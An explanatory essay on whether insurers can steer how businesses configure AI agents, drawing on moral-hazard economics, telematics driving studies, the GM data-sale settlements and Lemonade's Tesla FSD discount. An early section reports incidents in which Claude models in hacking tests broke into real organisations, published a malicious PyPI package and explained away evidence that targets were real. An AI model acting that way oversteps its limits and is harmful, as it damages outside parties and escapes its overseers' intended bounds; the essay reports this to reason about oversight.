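# Insurance pricing of AI agent configurations as a form of oversight

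## How an insurance premium could change an AI agent's settings

An AI agent is software that runs on a large language model and uses tools to carry out tasks, such as sending email, running code, changing records or paying out money. A business that uses an agent can buy insurance against the money it may lose when the agent goes wrong and the compensation it may owe to people the agent harms. Insurance pricing of agent configurations is the proposal that insurers charge more for risky set-ups and less for safe ones, so that running an agent carefully saves the business money. The proposal is part of a wider argument about insurance as a substitute for regulation. According to an article from the Cato Institute, for instance, private insurers already replace or add to some of the work governments do in setting standards and monitoring safety.

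The proposal makes sense only if settings matter, and accidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest that they matter a good deal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic believes that none of the four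 incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline, as intended.

The models also behaved badly. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the incidents mainly to operational problems that led the models to attack real systems they believed were part of the exercise. By September, the company considered this too generous, having found that the models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers edited the record of the PyPI incident to make the real-world stakes clearer, Mythos 5 mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated rerun, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

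For a business that uses AI models rather than building them, though, the choice of model is a setting, and so are the filters around it. The test models ran without the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's products. Anthropic found that the filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth.

A business that puts an agent to work is its deployer, as distinct from the company that built the underlying model. The configuration is the whole set of choices that the deployer controls: model version, instructions, tools, permissions, spending limits, filters and the points at which a human must approve. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that insurers should care less about whether a firm uses AI than about what authority it has handed over. The same model may pose a modest risk as a drafting assistant under constant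 supervision and a much larger one inside a payment system. Zhu would therefore make the degree of autonomy a leading rating factor, meaning a feature of the insured that raises or lowers the premium. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give similar advice, urging insurers to price according to a system's specifications and safeguards. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in such a market.)

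### From liability to the settings

A premium can change an agent's settings only if several conditions are met. The deployer must be liable for the harm its agent does, or suffer the loss itself, because otherwise it has nothing to insure. It must then buy cover. The insurer must be able to see the setting and make the premium depend on it. Finally, the deployer must notice the price difference and find it cheaper to change the setting than to keep paying the higher premium.

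If any one of these steps fails, the premium has no effect on the agent. The pricing step mostly fails at present. According to Trout and colleagues, most of insurers' exposure to agents comes from existing cyber, professional and general liability policies, and insurers have not priced it. Insurers call this silent cover, meaning cover for AI losses under a policy that doesn't mention AI.

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that grants refunds, and that the agent, acting alone, has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, perhaps by paying thousands of fraudulent claims before anyone notices. If a human must approve large refunds, the chance falls to 0.5% and the loss to $400,000, because the reviewer catches the problem sooner. These approvals cost $15,000 a year in staff time.

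The insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its average size. It then adds a loading for its costs, its profit and the capital it holds against bad years. The example uses a flat 40% loading, although real insurers may add a larger one for rare, ruinous losses.

| | Agent acts alone | A human signs off |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss | 2% | 0.5% |
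| Size of the loss | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Premium if the insurer sees the setting | $28,000 | $2,800 |
| Premium if it cannot, and half the buyers use each setting | $15,400 | $15,400 |
| Premium if the policy covers only half the harm | $14,000 | $1,400 |

When the insurer can see whether sign-off is on, turning it on cuts the retailer's premium by $25,200. Sign-off costs $15,000, so the retailer turns it on and saves a net $10,200.

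Even without insurance, a retailer that had enough money to pay for its mistakes and understood the odds would have turned on sign-off, because spending $15,000 would have saved it $18,000 in expected losses. For a firm like that, a well-designed premium mostly restores an incentive that insurance would otherwise remove. The insurer may, however, know the odds better than the retailer does, and it turns a loss that comes perhaps once in fifty years into a yearly bill.

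### When the insurer cannot see the setting

Now suppose the insurer cannot tell which customers use sign-off. If half of them do, the average expected loss is $11,000, and every customer pays a premium of $15,400. A retailer with sign-off spends $30,400 in all, which is $15,000 more than a competitor that gets the same cover without it, so the sensible choice is to disable sign-off.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) state the extreme case, in which a fully insured party has no incentive to avoid an accident if nobody can observe its precautions. Insurance for AI agents is especially prone to this problem because their settings are so easy to change. A deployer could show the insurer its agent's approval step when applying for cover and remove it a week later.

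This also leaves the deployers worse off. If they all drop sign-off, the average expected loss rises to $20,000 and the premium to $28,000. If the insurer could see the setting, each deployer could have both sign-off and cover for a total of $17,800.

Some careful buyers will keep their approval step anyway, perhaps because company policy requires it. But they are paying $15,400 to insure an expected loss of $2,000, so many will drop their coverage. The buyers who remain are riskier on average, so the insurer raises its price, which drives out more of the careful ones. This is called adverse selection, where riskier buyers join a pool and safer ones leave it because the insurer cannot tell them apart.

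In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) proposed an explanation for why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. Applicants know more about their own health than an insurer can learn, so as the premium rises, the people still willing to buy are those who are surer of needing treatment. The average applicant therefore gets sicker, and there may be no price that works. Akerlof cited a 1956 survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. These figures are consistent with his explanation but don't prove it, since older people may also have had less money or less access to insurance through an employer.

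Competition between insurers makes a shared price even harder to sustain. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) model buyers who differ only in their chance of an accident, which they know and insurers do not. Suppose every insurer sells the same policy at the same price. A rival can then offer slightly less cover for a lower premium. Low-risk buyers switch because they expect to claim less often, while high-risk buyers keep the fuller policy. The original policy starts to lose money because it no longer has the low-risk buyers.

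Only an arrangement with two policies can last. High-risk buyers get full cover at a price that matches their risk, and low-risk buyers get a cheap policy with so little cover that high-risk buyers do not want it. Even this can collapse if there are few high-risk buyers, because an insurer can then draw everyone back into a shared policy, which cannot last either. A careful deployer in such a market would have to carry much of its own risk to prove that it was careful. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that this sacrifice benefits nobody, since it leaves high-risk buyers no better off.

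These models assume that the buyer knows its own risk, which is doubtful for AI agents. Anthropic reported that neither it nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the test environments, knew the internet connection was open. If an insurer's form had asked whether the test machines could reach the internet, Anthropic would have given an honest but wrong answer. The same form would have worked well enough for a different incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where the testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A questionnaire can reveal risks that the deployer has chosen, but someone has to examine the running system to find those it has overlooked.

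### Deductibles and monitoring

One of insurers' two standard answers to moral hazard is to leave part of the loss with the buyer. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed mathematically that whenever the insurer cannot observe precautions, the best accident policy includes a deductible, meaning that the policyholder pays the first part of any loss.

A deductible is a weak tool for the refund agent. Without sign-off, the retailer expects to pay 2% of the deductible each year. With sign-off, it expects to pay at most $2,000 a year, since its losses are only $400,000 and come once in 200 years. The deductible must be $850,000 on a $1 million loss for the difference to reach the $15,000 that sign-off costs each year. A retailer that is especially averse to large losses would respond to a smaller deductible, but it would still have to be very large, because the retailer pays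 for sign-off every year and pays the deductible only once in several decades. A policy with such a large deductible covers very little.

The insurer can also observe how much care the policyholder takes. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analysed care that the insurer observes separately from care that it does not, and most later work on the subject uses this distinction. Full observation is often impossible or too expensive, but Holmstrom proved that, in his model, any extra information about how much care someone takes, however imperfect, allows a contract that leaves both sides better off.

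Deployers may not take a precaution even when it would bring a net gain. Suppose the insurer of the refund agents runs an automated check for whether sign-off is on, and the check is right 80% of the time. The insurer sets premiums to match the average risk in each group, so deployers that pass pay $7,840 and those that fail pay $22,960. The difference is $15,120, but turning on sign-off only raises a deployer's chance of passing from 20% to 80%. It therefore lowers the expected premium by $9,072, which is too little to get deployers to turn it on.

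If the check is right 90% of the time, the expected saving is $16,128 and sign-off becomes worth buying. Errors reduce the saving because they mix careful deployers with others in each price group, which narrows the gap between the two prices, and because they make a careful deployer less likely to get the lower price. An insurer whose checks are only moderately accurate may therefore price more accurately than one that doesn't check at all, but still not change any customer's behaviour.

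### Firms that cannot pay and victims who cannot claim

The retailer in this example has so far been able to pay for the harm it causes, but many businesses could not. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considered a party with assets of $30,000 that might cause $100,000 of damage. Because it can lose at most $30,000, it takes too little care to prevent the accident. It also has little reason to insure, because 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for liability that it would never have to meet.

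Suppose a small firm with assets of $200,000 uses the refund agent. Sign-off now reduces the firm's expected payout from $4,000 a year to $1,000, and an owner who looks only at the averages will not spend $15,000 to save $3,000. Sign-off and insurance together would cost $17,800, compared with $4,000 for going without both, so the firm will not buy even a policy priced fairly on its settings, and premiums cannot influence how it configures the agent.

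Shavell found that risk-averse firms will buy cover once their assets pass a certain level, and will then take the right amount of care if insurers can observe their precautions. The problem is also milder where the law makes firms pay only for negligence, which gives them a strong reason to take reasonable care, since they then owe nothing. Lawmakers could instead make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concluded that this tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe care and to weaken it when they cannot. Forcing small deployers to insure would thus help only if insurers could already observe their settings.

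Even with good observation, an insurer prices only the claims it expects to pay, and some harm never becomes a claim. Suppose half the damage from the refund agent falls on people who cannot claim, such as customers who are wrongly refused a refund and each lose too little to justify a lawsuit. The policy then covers an expected loss of $10,000 without sign-off and $1,000 with it. The premiums fall to $14,000 and $1,400, and the difference between them shrinks to $12,600.

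Sign-off still costs $15,000, so the retailer leaves it off and saves $2,400 a year, although it would have prevented $18,000 of harm. This is the wrong result, even though the insurer saw the setting and priced it correctly, and the retailer responded sensibly to the price.

Uncounted harm of this kind need not be trivial. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations that its models had broken into, and the two it reached had not noticed the intrusion. Victims who do not know about a loss will not claim for it. Insurers may also have reason to leave more harm uncounted. Avraham and Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers push losses onto policyholders or their victims, which lowers the insurer's costs without reducing the harm. Excluding a type of loss from a policy saves an insurer as much as making the agent safer would, and is much easier.

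### Four tests for an insurance market

Whether insurers can discipline deployers is partly a question of fact, and other kinds of insurance have long tried something similar. Four questions help compare them.

The insurer needs to see the behaviour during the life of the policy, and a form that the customer filled in at the start is weak evidence of it. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between them is only suggestive, but it gives little confidence that underwriters know what their customers are running.

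Low claims among customers with a safety discount do not show that the discount changed their behaviour, because careful people are the most likely to apply for one. An insurer can profit from finding careful customers without making anyone more careful. Better evidence would be the same policyholders acting differently once their premium depended on what they did.

A premium may not lead a company to take a precaution if the policy covers only part of the harm its agent could cause. In the refund agent example, half the harm was uncovered, and the retailer did not buy sign-off at $15,000. It would have done so at $10,000, because the gap in coverage that matters depends on the cost of the precaution.

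Insurance depends on the losses of many customers averaging out, and Rothschild and Stiglitz limited their model to risks of that kind, excluding nuclear war, floods and plagues. Imagine 1,000 retailers whose refund agents all act alone. They pay $28 million a year in premiums against expected claims of $20 million, which is a comfortable margin if their accidents are unrelated. But if they all use the same model, and a faulty update causes a loss at one in ten, the insurer faces $100 million in claims at once. This is a correlated loss, in which a single cause affects many policyholders together. AI agents are prone to such losses because, by Trout and colleagues' count, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. An insurer that fails or leaves the market after such a loss can no longer influence how its former customers run their agents.

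## Monitored driving in US motor insurance

Car insurers usually judge how someone drives from indirect signs. A US insurer typically takes a base rate for the state, multiplies it by rating factors for the driver, the car, the neighbourhood, past accidents and the amount of cover, and adds a loading. Past claims are a limited guide because they are so rare. Telematics devices and apps give insurers more direct evidence by reporting how far, how fast and how smoothly someone drives.

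Motor insurance is a good first case for the four questions because the same companies hold both the driving records and the claims. This lets researchers check whether drivers who earn a discount have fewer accidents, and whether they would have had fewer anyway.

### How a monitoring programme works

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied the first major programme of this kind in the US. Its data covered more than 1 million customers of a large, unnamed insurer in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. The average customer made a liability claim (one for harm to someone else) about once every ten years.

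Just before seeing the insurer's prices, new customers had to decide whether to accept monitoring. Those who accepted got a discount on their first six-month premium, 4.6% on average, regardless of how they then drove. The insurer mailed them a small device that plugged into the car, and they had until the end of the fifth month to record between 100 and 150 days of driving. High mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking worsened a driver's score. Drivers did not know exactly how each habit affected the discount, but they could look up their trips online, and the device beeped when it recorded something that would count against them.

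The score affected the price only at renewal, after those first six months, usually as a discount and occasionally as a surcharge. The average monitored driver got about 7% off at renewal, and the discount continued at later renewals. During a two-month grace period, the insurer told drivers what discount to expect, and they could drop out without penalty. About 27% of drivers who started monitoring never finished, and nearly all of them left during the grace period.

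This insurer could see how its customers drove while insured, which is much better than relying on a form. But it monitored each driver for only a few months and then used the result to set prices for years.

### Careful driving and careful drivers

Careful drivers are more likely to volunteer for monitoring, so Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring. They had no claims records from before these customers joined, but if monitoring had made people drive more carefully, their claims should have risen once the device was removed.

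Claims can also rise or fall for unrelated reasons. To allow for this, they subtracted the change among unmonitored customers over the same periods:

*Effect of monitoring = (claims after − claims during, for monitored drivers) − (claims after − claims during, for unmonitored drivers)*

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. Relative to the unmonitored group, claims among monitored drivers rose by 0.9 per 100 drivers per six months once monitoring ended, which means their claims had been 23% lower during the monitored period than afterwards. The average driver had used the device for only 142 days of that period, and Jin and Vasserman calculated that a full six months of monitoring would have cut claims by about 30%. They found no such change when they repeated the comparison for later periods, in which nobody had a device, so the two groups' claim rates do not seem to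 have been diverging anyway.

In the first six months, monitored drivers had 1.4 fewer claims per 100 than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. Monitoring itself accounts for 0.9 of that difference, or 64%. The rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to sign up. An insurer that attributed the whole difference to monitoring would have overstated its effect by more than half.

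The extra care did not last, since claims rose again after the device was removed. Jin and Vasserman also used drivers' earlier speeding records to check whether monitoring had taught people to drive better, and found no clear evidence that it had. But the drivers who had completed monitoring were still 22% safer than the unmonitored group in the following six months. Their scores also predicted their later claims well. The fifth of drivers with the best scores had about 60% fewer claims than the unmonitored group, while the fifth with the worst scores had about 40% more. After the first six months, the programme therefore mainly helped the insurer price risk more accurately.

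The 30% figure may not apply to drivers in general, because people who volunteer may find it easier than others to change how they drive. Jin and Vasserman also could not separate the effect of the discount from the effect of knowing that someone was watching. Still, the study is fairly strong evidence that a premium tied to observed behaviour can prevent accidents, at least while the observation continues.

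### Why few drivers signed up

Between 10% and 20% of new customers completed monitoring, depending on the state and the year. In the three Midwestern states that Jin and Vasserman examined most closely, 15.3% of eligible customers did. Most drivers in those states used other insurers, so the programme reached about 3% of the market. Even a 30% fall in claims among 3% of drivers would remove less than 1% of the market's accidents.

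One obstacle to participation was that people disliked being monitored. In theory, adverse selection should have kept participation growing, since each group of safe drivers that signed up would leave a riskier and more expensive pool behind. But Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would have needed an expected gain of $93 to take part, perhaps because of the loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully or the bother of making another decision. The average liability premium was $380 for six months, so the sign-up discount and the first renewal discount together were worth only about $44 in the first year. Riskier drivers disliked monitoring more, which made them less likely to agree to it.

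Competition was the other obstacle. If the insurer had imposed a large surcharge on drivers who refused monitoring, many would have bought a cheaper policy elsewhere. In Jin and Vasserman's model, the most profitable surcharge was only 2.7%. Yet the average customer could have saved $284 a year by switching insurers but didn't, so a modest price difference may not be enough to get people to act.

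Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme still produced a net gain of $13.3 per driver per year. This is an average over everyone in their model, including the many drivers without a device. Consumers gained $11.6 and the insurer made $7.9 more in profit, while its competitors lost $6.2 because some of their safer customers left. Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from safer driving, and most of the rest came from better pricing.

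The insurer kept its scores secret, so competitors could not tell which of its customers were safe drivers. It could therefore keep the safe drivers without passing on the full saving to them. Jin and Vasserman modelled a law that would force the insurer to share its scores. Competitors could then use the scores to lure away the safest drivers without having paid for any monitoring, and the insurer would have less reason to offer a generous discount for signing up.

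| | What the insurer actually did | Most profitable pricing, data kept private | Forced data sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sign-up discount | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of the market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Change in total gain per driver per year | – | +$8.4 | +$2.9 |

Jin and Vasserman conclude that, compared with the most profitable pricing, which the insurer had not adopted, forced data sharing would reduce monitoring and leave consumers worse off. Compared with the insurer's actual pricing, it would have slightly increased both monitoring and the total gain. The model assumes that competitors would not start their own monitoring programmes. Jin and Vasserman suggest a compromise, similar to a patent, in which the insurer could keep the data to itself for a short time but would then have to share it.

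### Which driving habits changed

Claims data show that monitored drivers had fewer accidents, but they don't show what those drivers did differently. In *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017) used a major US insurer's daily driving records and its data on more than 100,000 new customers who had asked for a quote between March 2012 and November 2014. Customers who chose monitoring used a device for six months and received an immediate warning when they braked hard and a weekly email about their driving. They could earn a lasting discount, which averaged 12%, and the insurer never charged them more than customers who had declined monitoring.

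Soleymanian and colleagues found that monitored drivers were braking hard 21% less often after six months. Younger drivers improved faster than older ones, and women improved more than men. The study found no significant change in how far people drove.

A likely reason is that braking gently takes little effort, while driving less means giving up trips or making them another way. A discount that depends on several habits gives drivers only a weak reason to change the hardest one. Soleymanian and colleagues cite a prediction from earlier research that people would drive about 10% less if their insurer charged them by the mile. If deployers respond the same way, a general discount for good practice might lead them to fix their easiest problems but leave out human approval, which takes staff time every day. A separate price for each important setting would probably work better.

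The drivers may have been responding mainly to the warnings and emails rather than to the discount. Soleymanian and colleagues tested this by comparing states with and without no-fault insurance, under which injured drivers claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the crash. Premiums are typically higher in no-fault states, so a percentage discount is worth more money there. Drivers in those states improved more, even though all participants received the same kind of feedback. This suggests that the money mattered, although no-fault states may also differ from the others in ways that affect driving.

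Soleymanian and colleagues had readings only from the months when the device was in the car. Their records therefore could not show whether some drivers cut their mileage as soon as they installed it, or whether drivers kept braking gently after securing their discount. Jin and Vasserman found that claims rose after monitoring ended, which suggests that many drivers did not keep braking gently.

### Drivers scored without their knowledge

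The drivers in both studies had agreed to monitoring, but many General Motors (GM) customers had not knowingly done so, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In a complaint announced in January 2025, the FTC alleged that GM had used a misleading sign-up process for OnStar, its connected-car service, and for its Smart Driver feature. The FTC said that GM often told customers Smart Driver would help them assess their own driving, and that some did not realise they had signed up for it.

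GM collected some drivers' locations as often as every three seconds, along with each instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. It sold the data to companies that compile reports on consumers, and insurers used these reports to set premiums and to refuse cover. One customer complained to GM, "They said nothing about reporting it to a third party."

GM sold the driver data to the brokers LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics and reportedly earned about $20 million nationwide from the sales, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the states alleged GM had promised customers not to give insurers their data without consent, then signed contracts indicating that the brokers planned to do so.

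GM has since settled with several authorities. In January 2026, the FTC finalised an order that bars GM from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get customers' express consent before it collects or shares data from their cars, with a few exceptions such as emergencies. In May, GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million. The largest settlement came in October, when GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 other states and the District of Columbia (Stempel, 2026, *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Privacy Claims*). The attorneys general said that GM had sold the data of nearly 10.3 million drivers (Law360, *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*).

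California drivers seem to have avoided higher premiums. The California Attorney General thinks this is probably because state law prohibits insurers from using driving data to set rates. The same law would prevent an insurer there from rewarding careful driving in the way the two studies describe.

A similar dispute in Texas remains unresolved. In January 2025, the state sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity. According to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), Texas alleges that Arity paid developers millions of dollars to put its tracking software into phone apps, choosing apps that already used location so that people would not notice. The software allegedly took readings every 15 seconds or less and helped Allstate build a database on more than 45 million Americans. Texas says insurers then used the data to justify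 higher premiums. Allstate disputes this account, saying in a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Texas AG Ken Paxton sues Allstate over collection of driver data* that consumers consent "in a simple and transparent way" and that Arity complies with the law.

The courts have so far considered where Texas can bring its case. In April 2025, a trial judge ruled that neither Allstate nor Arity had enough of a presence in Texas for the state to sue them there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). Texas appealed. The appeals court justices seemed divided at a May 2026 hearing about Arity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026).

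Secret monitoring may well help an insurer predict claims and sort its customers by risk. But it doesn't prevent accidents, because drivers who don't know about the score have no reason to brake more gently. They find out only when their premium goes up, if at all. In Jin and Vasserman's study, most of the gain from monitoring came from preventing accidents.

Reselling drivers' data may also make people less willing to join honest programmes. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* describes a large online experiment in which people could sell psychological data that identified them. They were less willing to sell, and asked for more money, when the experiment highlighted that the buyer could resell the data. The experiment did not involve driving data, but it suggests that scandals over resale could make drivers even more reluctant to accept monitoring.

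### From drivers to deployers

The evidence from motor insurance supports the idea of charging deployers according to how they run their agents. Drivers changed their behaviour for fairly modest discounts, even though they did not know the exact formula. Insurers of AI agents should also expect careful businesses to volunteer first, which would make the loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) look better than it would if all businesses took part.

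A short period of monitoring would be much less useful for AI agents. It worked for drivers because people differ in lasting ways, so someone who drives well for five months is likely to remain safer than average. But a business can change its agent's settings overnight. The retailer in the earlier example could keep human sign-off during a five-month trial, earn its discount and then remove the sign-off, so the insurer would learn little from the trial about the following year.

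A setting such as an approval step is easier to maintain than careful driving, which takes effort on every trip and faded when monitoring stopped. The step stays in place until someone removes it, and software can check continuously whether it is still there. An insurer could therefore make the discount depend on the setting remaining on, perhaps using telemetry (usage and safety data that a running system reports automatically) from the company that supplies the model. The deployer would need to know about this reporting, for the same reason GM's customers needed to know about theirs.

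Insurers would find it harder to work out how much each agent setting is worth than to price monitored driving. Jin and Vasserman had records for hundreds of thousands of drivers in similar cars, and crashes are common enough to produce useful statistics, so they could show that driving scores predicted claims. Insurers have no comparable record for AI agents, which do many different jobs and may behave differently after each model update. Until they have one, the discount for a setting will depend largely on the insurer's judgement.

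Motor insurance also leaves some harm uncovered. Every state in Jin and Vasserman's study required liability insurance, but the minimum policy had a limit of between $25,000 and $100,000 per accident, depending on the state, and about 36% of drivers bought no more than that. A serious crash can easily cost more. But drivers also have a strong reason to be careful because they may be hurt themselves, whereas a company whose agent wrongly refuses refunds may make money from the mistake.

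Crashes mostly happen one at a time, so a motor insurer can usually cover its claims from the premiums of the many customers who did not crash. This is less certain when the same software drives many cars, as with the Teslas for which the insurer Lemonade offers cheaper cover.

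## Half-price insurance for miles driven by Tesla's software

Since January 2026, the New York insurer Lemonade has sold a car policy that charges about half as much for a mile when Tesla's software is driving as when a person is. The software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes on city streets and highways, but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The monitoring programmes that Jin and Vasserman studied based prices on people's driving habits. Lemonade's price also depends on whether an AI system is on and which version the car has, so its policy is a closer parallel to charging a business for how it configures an agent.

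### How the price works

Lemonade charges a monthly base rate plus a fee for every mile, typically a few cents, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*. In Lemonade's *LMND Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, executives described separate prices for a parked car, a car driven by a human and a car driven by AI. With the customer's permission, Lemonade collects data directly from the car through Tesla's Fleet API, which shows which miles FSD drove. Customers don't have to install a device or report their mileage.

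Suppose a Tesla owner drives 1,000 miles a month and pays a base rate of $40, plus 6 cents for each mile driven manually and 3 cents for each mile driven by the software.

| | All manual | Half by software | All by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Manual miles | $60 | $30 | $0 |
| Software miles | $0 | $15 | $30 |
| Month's bill | $100 | $85 | $70 |

The 50% discount takes at most 30% off this bill, because it doesn't apply to the base rate. The owner also needs Tesla's FSD software. Stumpf reported in *Tesla FSD Super Users Can Now Get Half-Price Car Insurance* that Tesla planned to stop offering FSD as a one-time purchase in February 2026, after which new users might have to subscribe for $99 a month. At a saving of 3 cents a mile, this owner would need to have the software drive 3,300 miles a month to recover the subscription fee.

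Some owners will save more, since Teslas are expensive to insure. *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026) cites an average Tesla premium of $4,149 a year, compared with $2,513 for all vehicles. Even so, the discount probably has more effect on how often people use software they already have than on whether they buy it.

The policy went on sale in Arizona on January 26 and in Oregon a month later. Indiana and Colorado followed in June, and Tennessee on August 3, according to Basenor's *Lemonade's 50% FSD Insurance Discount Reaches Tennessee*. Sales began in Missouri on September 2 (CollisionWeek, *Lemonade Launches Both Car and Autonomous Car Insurance in Missouri*, 2026). By November 5, Lemonade was offering the policy in six states (Lemonade, 2026).

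At first, only Teslas with the newer Hardware 4 onboard computer qualified. In October, Lemonade (2026) extended the policy to older cars running a software version called FSD V14 Lite. Their owners get 30% off each software mile, according to Kavout's *Is Lemonade's Autonomous Car Insurance a Game Changer for LMND*, so a mile in the example would cost them 4.2 cents instead of 3. Ordinary people can therefore already buy a policy whose price depends on the version of an AI system.

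Lemonade can also see whether FSD is on throughout the policy. Its co-founder, Shai Wininger, told Reuters that "we see every minute, every second that you drive your car" (quoted in Slashdot's *US Insurer 'Lemonade' Cuts Rates 50% for Drivers Using Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'*). The discount applies mile by mile, so it ends as soon as the customer switches FSD off.

### Tesla's evidence for the discount

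The case for charging half price comes largely from Tesla, which makes the software. Lemonade tells customers that it bases the discount on Tesla's safety data, which it interprets as showing that FSD miles are twice as safe as manual ones. According to ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software* (2026), Wininger said that Lemonade combines the signals from Tesla's cars with its own insurance data but gave no details of what Tesla had provided. He also said neither company pays the other under the agreement.

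Tesla's figures, as Lemonade reports them, show 52% fewer crashes with FSD overall, with a 63% reduction on ordinary roads but only 14% on highways. Lemonade advertises the same 50% discount for every FSD mile. By these figures, the discount is too large on highways and, if anything, too small on ordinary roads, where the software seems to help most.

Some drivers may turn on FSD just to get the discount. A blogger for Abstract Ocean, a Tesla accessories shop, wrote in *Lemonade Insurance & Tesla FSD* that the discount would make him more inclined to turn on FSD for boring stretches of highway, "purely for the insurance arbitrage". This is one person's guess about his own behaviour, but the discount does encourage it. Lemonade could reduce the problem by setting different discounts for highways and other roads.

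The 50% discount is a poor measure of how much safer Lemonade thinks Tesla's software is. *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe*, a later piece of Lemonade marketing, cites newer Tesla figures of seven times fewer collisions, both major and minor. That would be a reduction of about 86%, yet the discount is still 50%. Lemonade may not fully trust the new figures, or it may be keeping some of the savings. On the earnings call, its executives said that they set prices to maximise gross profit, and that the FSD discount helps them attract customers more cheaply.

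Tesla also sells car insurance, but its discount is much smaller. According to Electrek, customers who use FSD for at least half their miles get at most 10% off, and only on certain parts of the policy. Lemonade's and Tesla's percentages apply to different amounts, so they can't be compared directly, as Electrek does when it calls Lemonade's discount five times bigger. In the example above, a Lemonade customer who uses the software for half their miles saves 15% of the whole bill.

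Tesla has the most data, so its smaller discount casts a little doubt on Lemonade's larger one. But Tesla also adjusts premiums using a score for habits such as hard braking and following too closely, so its customers may receive some of the benefit of safer driving through that score.

### How a crash comparison can mislead

Stumpf notes that some experts on autonomous vehicles think Tesla's safety data may be misleading. One possible reason is that people choose when to use the software. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles elsewhere, and that FSD makes no difference on either kind of road. If 80% of software miles are on highways, the software's crash rate is 1.6 per million miles. If only 40% of manual miles are on highways, the human rate is 2.8. The software would then appear to prevent 43% of crashes even though it prevents none.

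Tesla's separate figures for highways and other roads deal with the most basic form of this problem. But "other roads" include quiet suburban streets and busy city junctions. Drivers may also turn the software off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, in which case the hardest miles count as human-driven.

The comparison also depends on how crashes are counted when a driver takes over just beforehand, so a published percentage means little without that rule. Suppose humans and software each drive 10 million miles. There are 10 crashes with the software on, 20 during ordinary manual driving, and 5 just after a driver has grabbed the wheel to avoid an accident that the software was about to cause. The software has 60% fewer crashes than humans (10 against 25) if those last 5 count as human crashes, but only 25% fewer (15 against 20) if they count as software crashes.

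A fatal accident in Texas shows how hard it can be to classify a single crash. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car was reportedly using a driver assistance system (The Straits Times, *Tesla crash under investigation in US*, 2026). In July, federal investigators said that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which suggested that the software was not to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) describes this as the driver overriding Full Self-Driving.

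An insurer needs to know more than who caused a crash. Wininger has said that the discount reflects how much safer drivers are when they use the software, rather than how well the software drives alone. Crashes in which a driver presses the wrong pedal or misunderstands who is in control are therefore part of the risk of using FSD if supervising it makes those mistakes more likely, but not if the driver would have made the same mistake in any car. An investigation can establish what the driver did, but it's much harder to know what the driver would have done without FSD.

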